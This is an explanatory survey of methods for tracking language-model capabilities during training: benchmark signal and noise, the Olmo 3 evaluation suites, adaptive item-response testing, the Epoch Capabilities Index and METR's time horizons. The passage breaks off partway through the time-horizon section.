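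In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

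This explains how a gradual change can produce a sudden one. If 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, the typical run goes from failing to succeeding, although the probability of success rises by only 20 percentage points. A developer who trains one model of each size could see a jump, a smooth curve or even a decline, depending on luck.

Zhao and colleagues still saw the groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found two groups in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies, each with its last attention layer and output layer randomly reset, and trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% because they didn't give valid letters, while the rest scored at least 25%. The copies' losses also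 fell into two groups. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 copies performed at around chance or better. Resetting a few layers takes much less compute than training from scratch, but it may not produce the same variation as fully independent runs.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten differently seeded Pythia runs at each of five sizes to study when a skill appears during training. One task gives the model a sequence of numbers from 1 to 9, then repeats it up to the 8, so the next token should be 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, but at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

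The probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, although Schaeffer and colleagues assumed it would improve smoothly. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. To test what caused it, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which recovered most of the improvement.

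The result applies to single prompts. The average score over many prompts can rise smoothly even if the model learns each one suddenly. The average loss over many tokens can fall smoothly for the same reason.

Models can learn skills in a fairly stable order even when the timing varies between runs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes using the order in which models usually acquire skills to check whether a run is ahead of or behind schedule. The two findings are compatible if most skills shift earlier or later together, or if the timing varies less for models well above the smallest size that can learn the skill. In either case, a skill's late appearance in one run is weak evidence that a model of that size can't learn it.

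### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

Sampling becomes impractical when a model almost never succeeds, and the loss on ordinary text may be a poor guide to performance on the task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead run the model on an expert's solution and record the probabilities it assigns at each token. This requires one pass through the text and no sampled answers, so it takes little compute even for hard tasks.

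They use these probabilities to calculate ten quantities, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable tokens, and how uncertain the model is at that point. They average each quantity in eight ways, which produces 80 metrics. Some of the averages give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain.

They tested the metrics on 18 reasoning models from six families and six difficult benchmarks, using solutions written by three strong open models. To avoid metrics that happened to suit one test, they selected them on four benchmarks and tried them on the other two. They judged the metrics by rank correlation with actual accuracy, which is 1 if a metric puts the models in exactly the right order. The correlation was 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text, 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.81 for a combination.

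The poor result for ordinary loss doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because their models all had the same training data, tokenizer and architecture. Loss is a much weaker guide to capability across unrelated models, as is also the case for long-context skill.

Patel and colleagues also followed models through training. Their metrics changed smoothly, and they used early checkpoints to predict accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of existing methods. That is a much longer extrapolation than in the PassUntil study. They also cite other researchers' finding that only a minority of formulas relating task scores to scale extrapolate reliably, so a good fit to early checkpoints isn't enough to make a forecast reliable.

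Predicting the next step of an expert's solution is easier than writing a whole solution, because every earlier step is already correct. A checkpoint may assign a high probability to each expert step and still make an early mistake when it generates its own solution. This probability can therefore improve while accuracy is still zero, but only scoring the model's own answers can show when it begins to solve the task.

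## Choosing benchmarks for a pretraining run: Olmo 3

Scores on different benchmarks can rise at different stages of the same training run. Amazon trained HLAT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1.8 trillion tokens. In *HLAT*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a checkpoint about every 200 billion tokens. The model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks rose quickly at first and levelled off later in the run. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, barely changed for about a trillion tokens and then climbed.

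A developer who watched only the commonsense curve could have stopped the run early and missed most of the gain in arithmetic. One who watched only GSM8K could have decided after 800 billion tokens that the model was too small or needed more mathematical text. The model's score on factual questions rose almost in a straight line, which gave no reason for either decision.

The climb in arithmetic was small. HLAT-7B finished at 9.4% on GSM8K, with an uncertainty of 0.8 points, and the curve has only about nine checkpoints. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was falling for most of the run. Scores usually rise as it falls, so this may explain part of the late gain. The model trained on the same collection of text throughout, so a change of data can't explain the gain.

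Adding tests helps only if they can detect differences in capability. A group at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, developed a way to check this, and the institute then used it to choose the tests for its Olmo 3 models.

### Signal and noise

To choose training data for a large model, developers often train a small model on each candidate dataset and pick the dataset whose model scores best. This works only if the datasets would rank in the same order for large models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this with decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that rank the same way for small and large models, which would be 50% by chance.

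They expected decision accuracy to depend on two properties of a test. Noise is how much the score fluctuates near the end of one run:

noise = √( Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

where m₁ to mₙ are the scores of the last n checkpoints and m̄ is their mean. Signal is how far apart the test puts different models:

signal = max |sⱼ − sₖ| / s̄

where sⱼ and sₖ are the final scores of any two models trained with similar amounts of computation, and s̄ is the mean over all such models. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first quantity divided into the second. For example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal in one set of models, 0.056 and 0.054. But the noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so the ratios were 5.6 and 13.5.

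On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. A one-point lead for one dataset could therefore depend on which checkpoint came last. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models to see how much scores vary with the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests that fluctuated most between checkpoints also varied most between these runs, so comparing checkpoints from a single run is a reasonable substitute for training many models.

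The main experiment used models with 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict how 25 datasets would rank at 1 billion parameters. Across the benchmarks, signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, which leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. Heineman and colleagues also tried more than 20 measures of spread and kept the most predictive, which slightly inflates the result, though the standard deviation did almost as well.

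### Changing the metric, the items or the checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues tested three ways of raising the ratio. The most effective was to replace accuracy with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the reference answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Lower is better, and the model doesn't have to produce the answer. The table compares this measure with each test's usual score. Decision accuracy here measures how well models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking at 1 billion.

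| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

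With the usual scores, the small models' rankings on GSM8K and MATH were no better than chance. Scoring by bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks.

However, decision accuracy by definition uses the same metric for both model sizes. The 90% on MATH means that the small-model and large-model rankings by bits per byte usually agree. It doesn't show that the winning dataset also produces more correct answers.

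The next remedy is to drop noisy subtasks. Of MMLU's 57 subjects, the 16 with the highest ratios had a better combined ratio than the full test, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, keeping only six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Using more questions doesn't necessarily reduce noise. Scores on 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a simpler science test, fluctuated less than scores on all of AutoBencher.

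Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor items. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their items, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about seven would be there by chance, so this is weak evidence. Dropping a subject could also hide progress during a run, because the model may be improving at that subject.

The last remedy is to average the scores of several checkpoints. When the scores of 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models, this raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most single tasks the change was less than a percentage point, and on a few it was slightly negative. Averaging helped more consistently partway through training, when a moving average of the scores predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint at almost every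 step.

### Grouping the tests

Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose main training stage covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite of 43 tasks that guided the models' development. Heineman and several of his co-authors were on the Olmo 3 team.

The Olmo 3 team first grouped benchmarks that rank models in a similar order, using 23,000 scores from 70 open models. An algorithm repeatedly merged the most similar groups, and the team chose by hand where to stop. They also moved some tasks so that each group had a single format. This produced six groups: science and technology multiple choice, other multiple choice, short written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

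The groups match the kinds of data the team wanted to test. In one experiment, extra training on Python code raised the score on HumanEval programming problems from 21.5% to 35.1%, while the MMLU score fell from 56.6% to 54.3%. A single average over all tests would have mixed the two effects.

The grouping also showed that a test's format matters as much as its content. Tests with written answers ranked models differently from multiple-choice tests. One reason is that a written answer counts as correct only if it matches a list of accepted answers, and these lists are often incomplete. The team therefore made multiple-choice versions of five written-answer tests, using a language model to write the wrong options. On the written version of CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 out of 100 and Olmo 3 32B scored 74.1, which would suggest a very large difference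 in reading ability. On the multiple-choice version, they scored almost the same, at 95.8 and 96.4.

### An Easy suite for small models and a Main suite for large ones

Ettinger and colleagues scored models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations to find out which benchmarks can measure progress at each level of compute. To compare datasets, they trained models from scratch with up to 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Even the largest of these models scored too close to the floor on the usual mathematics and code benchmarks to show improvement.

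The Olmo 3 team therefore built two suites. The Easy suite measures bits per byte on reference answers and showed differences even between models with 190 million parameters. For mathematics, the reference answer is a full human-written solution. The Main suite uses the usual scores, and the team relied on it during the final training run and the later stage with higher-quality data.

Suppose the reference answer is ten bytes long and its probability rises from 2⁻³⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ between two checkpoints. The score improves from 30/10 = 3 bits per byte to 20/10 = 2. The answer has become about a thousand times more probable, from one in a billion to one in a million, but accuracy can stay at zero. Even 100,000 sampled answers would have only a 9% chance of including the right one. An answer that the model gives half the time scores 0.1 bits per byte, so almost all of the improvement in bits per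 byte happens before accuracy starts to rise.

The team used the Easy suite to decide how much text to take from each source. They trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted formulas that predict bits per byte from the mixture. In models with 1 billion parameters, the web-text mixture they chose improved on the natural proportions by 0.056 bits per byte on average, enough to make a ten-byte answer about 1.5 times as probable. It was worse on 13 of 54 tasks, by at most 0.035 bits per byte.

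Another new measure tracks how well a model predicts real conversations with chatbots. Ordinary perplexity would partly reflect how well the model had picked up the style of these conversations. To reduce this effect, the team lightly trained a small model on a sample of them and excluded the tokens that became much more probable. Like LongPPL, the measure uses reference models to choose which tokens to score.

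### Noisy tests and tests kept in reserve

Ettinger and colleagues measured noise for the main training stage using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo 2 13B. They measured signal using ten models from other developers, trained with a similar amount of compute. They removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. They kept CruxEval, which asks what a program will output, but reported it separately because its noise would have dominated the code average. They also scored full test sets instead of samples of 1,000 items, and sampled more answers per item on some tests.

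The combined scores were then less noisy, relative to the differences between models, than individual benchmarks were. Averaging doesn't always help. At the size of OLMo 2 32B, Heineman and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 1 for an average of knowledge tests, compared with 27 for TriviaQA alone. Averaging works poorly when one test is much noisier than the others, so the Olmo 3 team dealt with the noisy tests first.

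Choosing data by repeatedly checking the same tests can also tune a model to those tests. The team therefore set aside four benchmarks and didn't run them on Olmo 3 until release. The institute's earlier paper, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), had recommended this practice and reported that most gains on the development tests carried over to unseen ones. Olmo 3 32B scored higher than OLMo 2 32B on all four reserved tests, with 22% versus 8% on a programming test.

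But the model with the higher group average doesn't always score higher on the reserved test. Gaperon 8B, a model from another developer, averaged 16.9% on the suite's mathematics group, against 54.7% for Olmo 3 7B. On the reserved mathematics test, however, Gaperon scored 34.1% and Olmo 23.7%. The reason isn't clear from the scores alone.

### Averaging parameters to see past a high learning rate

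Even a well-chosen test can understate progress in the middle of a run. While the learning rate is high, each step changes the parameters a lot, and a checkpoint usually scores worse than it would after a short period of training with a falling rate. Developers can branch off from the main run, lower the rate to zero and test the result. Ettinger and colleagues considered this practical for their 7-billion-parameter model but thought it would take too much compute for the 32-billion-parameter one. There they averaged the parameters of four checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, and tested the averaged model.

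*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for averaging checkpoints as a substitute for lowering the learning rate. Averaged checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate did much better early on than models whose rate had been lowered, and about as well later. Because averaging can recover ability that single checkpoints don't show, a flat curve of raw scores at a high learning rate is weak evidence that learning has stopped.

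The benefit of checkpoint averaging seems to shrink once the learning rate has come down. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried several averages at the end of training and found a trade-off rather than a decisive gain in capability. For the 70-billion-parameter version of HLAT, averaging the last two checkpoints raised the mean score from about 60.3% to 60.8%, a gain too small to be sure of.

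In the Olmo 3 run, 1,000 steps covered about 8 billion tokens, so the four averaged checkpoints spanned about 24 billion tokens, and the average can't show when a change happened more precisely than that.

### When a better likelihood doesn't bring better answers

A right answer can become more probable and still be less probable than a wrong one. Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Canada, and training raises the probability of "Ottawa" from 2⁻¹² to 2⁻⁶. The score improves from 2 bits per byte to 1. If the probability of "Toronto" rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻⁴ over the same period, the wrong answer remains four times as probable as the right one.

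Even when the right answer does gain on its rivals, accuracy doesn't improve at a steady rate. To predict scores from the loss L on the reference answer, Heineman and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve:

score = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b and a + b are the two levels at which the score flattens out, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The following table uses invented values for a four-option test with a ceiling of 95% (a = 70, b = 25, k = −8 and L₀ = 1).

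| Loss on the reference answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 25.1% |
| 1.4 | 27.7% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% |
| 0.6 | 92.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.9% |

The loss falls by 0.4 in each row, but accuracy rises by about 32 points in the middle and by less than 3 at either end. A developer can use such a curve to estimate whether a falling loss is about to affect the score, but only after some models have reached the steep part, because earlier data doesn't show where the rise will begin.

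Bits per byte is a smoother metric than a benchmark's usual score, but it isn't always easier to predict. Heineman and colleagues used models with up to about 1 billion parameters to forecast results at 13 billion. Bits per byte gave the smaller error on 73% of the benchmarks, but it gave the larger error on SQuAD, a reading test (27.8%, compared with 7.6% for the usual score), and on Jeopardy, a trivia test (18.6%, compared with 3.5%).

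For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues directly compared bits per byte on the Easy suite with the usual scores on the Main suite, and report that the two rank models similarly. This is the right check, but its value depends on which models they compared. Larger models generally do better on both suites, so agreement across sizes is easy to get, but choosing between datasets requires agreement among models of the same size.

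The reference answers can also favour a particular style. Most of the programming languages in the Easy suite had no human solutions available, so the team had OpenAI's o4-mini write the solutions. A dataset could then score well partly because its code resembles o4-mini's.

### Spread between models and progress within one run

The signal-to-noise ratio was designed for choosing between models, so it doesn't directly show whether a test can track one model over time. Suppose 25 models trained on different data all finish with scores between 60% and 61% on a test, and the scores fluctuate by 0.2 points between checkpoints. The ratio is only about 5, since the means in the two formulas nearly cancel. But if each model gained 3 points over the last fifth of its run, that gain is 15 times the fluctuation, and the test tracks progress very well. Conversely, a test may separate models trained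 on different data even though each model's curve is flat.

Under the noise formula, even progress can count as noise. If a score rises by exactly 0.1 points at each of 30 checkpoints, its standard deviation is still about 0.9 points. A test on which the model is improving late in the run, as HLAT-7B was on GSM8K, would therefore look noisier than one on which it has stopped improving. Measuring fluctuations around a fitted trend line would avoid this. Developers following a single run could then compare the gain over an interval with those fluctuations.

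The ratio also depends on model size. Heineman and colleagues calculated it for four OLMo 2 models, taking the signal from other developers' models with similar training compute.

| Test | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
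| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

HellaSwag and SocialIQA become less informative as models improve, while MATH is nearly useless for the smallest model but one of the better tests for the largest. The usefulness of these tests may shift in the same way between early and late checkpoints of one long run, in which case the developer would need to change tests partway through. Scores from before and after the change won't form a continuous curve unless the developer runs both tests side by side for a while.

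### Few useful tests at the top

Ettinger and colleagues report that the Main suite was not saturated at large scale. This is true of the group averages, but some tests within the groups have very little room left for improvement. On the multiple-choice version of SQuAD, ten of the twelve large models in their comparison scored between 97.4% and 98.2%. Adding answer options fixed the problem of incomplete answer lists, but it also brought this test close to its ceiling.

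Other tests still have scores near zero. Olmo 3 32B solved 2.0% of a set of 180 LeetCode programming problems, and the best model in the comparison solved 13%. These problems have the most room to show further progress, but they barely affect the average. The code group has seven tests, so if a later checkpoint doubled its LeetCode score to 4%, the group average would rise by only 0.3 points. A developer would have to plot that test separately to notice the change. Another option is to use adaptive tests, which choose items to suit the model's level and so focus on those where its score can still change.

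## Adaptive tests and scales that join several benchmarks

Adaptive tests come from education, where a computer gives the student a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the checkpoints of a training run. Unlike the signal-to-noise ratio, which rates a whole test, the method rates each item separately and does so again for each checkpoint.

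The statistics behind it are called item response theory. The analyst starts with a table of which test takers got which items right, and uses it to estimate how able each test taker is and how hard each item is.

### How much one answer is worth

Hofmann and colleagues describe each item with two numbers. The probability that a model answers it correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's latent ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. If a is close to zero, strong models fail the item nearly as often as weak ones, which is often a sign of a wrong answer key.

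To place a new checkpoint on the scale, they keep a and b fixed for every item and choose the θ that makes the checkpoint's right and wrong answers most probable. They also mildly favor values of θ that are common among models.

Fisher information measures how much a single answer narrows down this estimate. For this model it is

I = a² · p · (1 − p)

The table gives the information from two items of difficulty 0.

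| Model's ability | Chance of a right answer, discrimination 1 | Information, discrimination 1 | Information, discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.010 |

A model at ability 3 nearly always gets the first item right, so the item provides less than a fifth as much information about it as about a model at ability 0. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 such items, it is 0.2 at ability 0 and 0.47 at ability 3. Reducing it to 0.2 at ability 3 would take about 550 of these items, or 100 items with a difficulty of 3.

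High discrimination doesn't help when an item is much too easy. The second item is four times as informative as the first for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, but less than a quarter as informative for a model at ability 3.

### Choosing the items one at a time

Fluid Benchmarking uses this formula to decide what to ask next:

1. Start from a default ability and give the checkpoint the item with the most information at that point. This first item is always the same.
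2. Mark the answer and estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
3. Calculate the information of every unused item at the new estimate, and give the checkpoint the one with the most.
4. Repeat until the checkpoint has answered a set number of items.

When Hofmann and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 7B on HellaSwag in this way, the procedure picked very easy items for the first checkpoints and harder ones as the model improved. They also tried stopping each test once the standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through.

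The procedure rarely picks faulty items, because an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination. Using a list of MMLU questions with known labelling errors, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 such questions in sets of 100 chosen by the procedure, compared with 0.75 in sets of 100 chosen at random.

### Results from six training runs

The experiment used 61 to 94 public checkpoints from each of six pretraining runs, from Pythia 2.8B to K2-65B. The six benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (a test of commonsense reasoning). Hofmann and colleagues estimated the item difficulties and discriminations from the results of 102 other pretrained models, leaving out close relatives of the six models. Each benchmark had its own ability scale.

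They judged the method on validity, step-to-step variation and monotonicity. For validity, they used a checkpoint's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that covers similar skills, such as MMLU for ARC-Challenge, and counted how many places the prediction was off. For step-to-step variation, they summed the absolute changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divided by the net change over the run. This ratio is about 1 for a curve that never reverses direction. For monotonicity, they used the absolute rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores.

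The middle column below gives ability estimates from random items, so readers can separate the effect of the scale from the effect of choosing items.

| Measure | Items | Accuracy, random items | Ability, random items | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Step-to-step variation (lower is better) | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
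| Step-to-step variation (lower is better) | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 100 items, the ability scale accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in rank distance, whereas the choice of items accounts for about 85% of the drop in variation. The scale's small contribution to reducing variation comes entirely from MMLU. On the other five benchmarks, ability estimates from random items varied more than accuracy did, averaging 17.2 compared with 13.8.

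Earlier methods that applied item response theory to a fixed subset of items were also noisy. With 100 items, tinyBenchmarks had a variation of 30.5, higher than that of accuracy on 100 random items. Other researchers had concluded from such results that item response theory held a "false promise" for language models. Hofmann and colleagues confirm that these methods are noisy, but attribute the noise to the fixed items rather than the theory.

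They had also suggested that an ability scale could delay saturation, because hard items affect it differently from easy ones. With this item model, that can happen only if checkpoints answer different items. On a fixed set, the estimate depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items the checkpoint got right. If all the discriminations are equal, the estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so ability ranks the checkpoints in the same order as accuracy and changes only the spacing between them.

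Converting accuracy to an ability scale widens the gaps between scores near the ceiling, but it doesn't make the test more sensitive, because it magnifies noise as well as gains. On 100 items with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, a rise in accuracy from 95% to 97% corresponds to a gain of 0.53 in ability, while a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to only 0.08. But the standard error of the ability estimate is also more than twice as large at 95% as at 50%. Measuring more precisely near the ceiling requires items whose difficulty is closer to the model's ability.

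Fluid Benchmarking with only 50 items also beat accuracy on the complete benchmarks on all three measures, though the result for variation looks odd. Full-benchmark accuracy had a variation of 23.8, more than twice that of accuracy on 500 random items, although using more items should reduce noise. The measure divides by the net change over a run, so a run that ends close to where it began can produce a huge value and dominate the average, which may have happened here.

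### Is a steadier curve evidence of learning?

Hofmann and colleagues use monotonicity to test for saturation, reasoning that a benchmark can still measure improvement if later checkpoints consistently score higher. Their main example is OLMo 2 7B on HellaSwag, with 500 items. Over the last 30% of training, accuracy on random items fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from Fluid Benchmarking kept rising. Over the whole run, monotonicity was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for Fluid Benchmarking.

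The whole-run monotonicity figures are weak evidence about the end of the run. A curve that climbed steadily through the first 70% of training and then wandered without direction, always above its earlier values, would still have a monotonicity of about 0.97, or 0.99 if the last stretch were perfectly level. The plot of the last 30% is better evidence, because less noise can reveal a trend but can't create one, though it covers only one model on one benchmark.

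A real upward trend in the score also doesn't show which skill is improving. Hofmann and colleagues first tried to put all six benchmarks on a single ability scale. As one model, Amber, was trained, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, but its estimated ability on the joint scale rose. The joint scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, which hid that Amber was becoming less truthful.

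Monotonicity ignores the sign of the correlation, so a curve that falls steadily also scores near 1. The measure is suitable for detecting whether a test still responds to training, but not for showing that the model is improving.

A more convincing check would test whether late gains on one benchmark predict late gains on another. The validity results suggest they do, but those results are averaged over whole runs, which include early checkpoints that differ so much that they are easy to rank. A developer could compare the rise in ability on HellaSwag with results on WinoGrande across the checkpoints from the last 30% of a run.

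### Items that no earlier model solved

The method estimates item difficulty from the results of the 102 older models, so it can't estimate how hard an item is if none of them solved it. All such items get the same maximum difficulty. A checkpoint that is better than all 102 models will quickly reach these items, and the method can't separate the hard ones from the very hard ones.

When a checkpoint gets every item right, there is no best estimate of its ability, because a higher ability always makes those answers more probable. Only the scoring method's prior, which favors common ability values, keeps the estimate finite. The reported ability then reflects that assumption more than the model's performance.

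Old difficulty estimates can also be wrong for a new model. If some items have leaked into its training data, they will be easier for it than they were for the older models, and its ability will look higher than it is. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly refitting the item model with fresh results. They also say item models need to be stable. A developer comparing ability estimates from before and after an update to the item model would need to put both on the same scale.

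### One scale for 38 benchmarks

When a test runs out of hard items, developers move to a harder test, but this breaks the curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins the pieces. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, and uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed with funding from Google DeepMind. The formula is nearly the same as the item model, except that it applies to a whole benchmark:

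score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted these parameters to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Models that took several tests provide the links. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1:

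| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | Not tested | 50% |

A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and 88% when its capability is 2 units higher. The middle model is therefore 2 units above the old one. It is also 2 units below the difficulty of test B, which equals the new model's capability. This puts the new model 4 units above the old one, although they have no test in common, and the formula predicts that the new model would score 98% on test A.

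The result depends on the middle model being equally good at both kinds of task. If its developers had trained it specially for test A and it scored 95% there, the estimated distance between the old and new models would grow from 4 units to 4.9, even though neither had changed. Such errors matter less when there are more links, so Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

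The formula fixes only the relative positions, so Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The published index uses the same method with newer data and different units.

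### What a single number leaves out

The index describes each model with one number, the same simplification that misled Hofmann and colleagues about Amber. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't describe a model fully, but find that it predicts scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude models are an exception. They do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, and worse on GeoBench, a multimodal test. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension with this kind of pattern, which he called "Claudiness".

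For a developer following one training run, the index therefore has the same drawback as a plain average over benchmarks, because it would mix gains and losses like those that extra Python code caused in the Olmo 3 experiment.

Because the method uses benchmark totals, it also can't pick out the informative items within a test. Splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its total weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same. Ho and colleagues chose totals because item-level results are often unavailable, but a developer who has tested every checkpoint of a single run has those results.

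Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so most scores are on the flat part of the curve near zero, where a large difference in difficulty hardly changes the expected score. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated these difficulties. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, where new models appear.

### Looking for a speed-up

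A continuous scale can show whether progress is getting faster. To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose rate of improvement suddenly doubled, generated benchmark scores for them and fitted the index to those scores. They then fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the best models, and counted a speed-up as detected if the slope was sufficiently steeper after the bend. When all models sped up and noise was moderate, they detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

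In its summary, Epoch AI describes this method as reliable at detecting speed-ups and a possible early warning. In the paper, Ho and colleagues more cautiously recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence. When they simulated progress with no speed-up, the method still reported a speed-up in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. At that average rate, if the pace of progress really doubled in one case out of ten and the method always caught it, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

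On real data, the method estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just below the study's twofold threshold. The change came several months before the first reasoning models, which might otherwise have seemed to be the cause.

More recently, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, used a similar index to compare Anthropic's current rate of progress with its past rate. It examined data inside the company from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

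So the choice of models affected the result, because a bend near the end of a curve always depends heavily on the last few points. METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

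### METR's time horizon and its 16-hour limit

METR's best-known measure uses a scale with a more intuitive unit. Instead of estimating a task's difficulty from the models that solve it, METR estimates how long a human expert would need, mostly by paying experts to do the task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve has the same shape as the item model:

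p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here ln h replaces ability and ln t replaces difficulty. Tasks near the model's level are again the most informative, so the suite has to contain tasks about as long as the horizon it is meant to measure.

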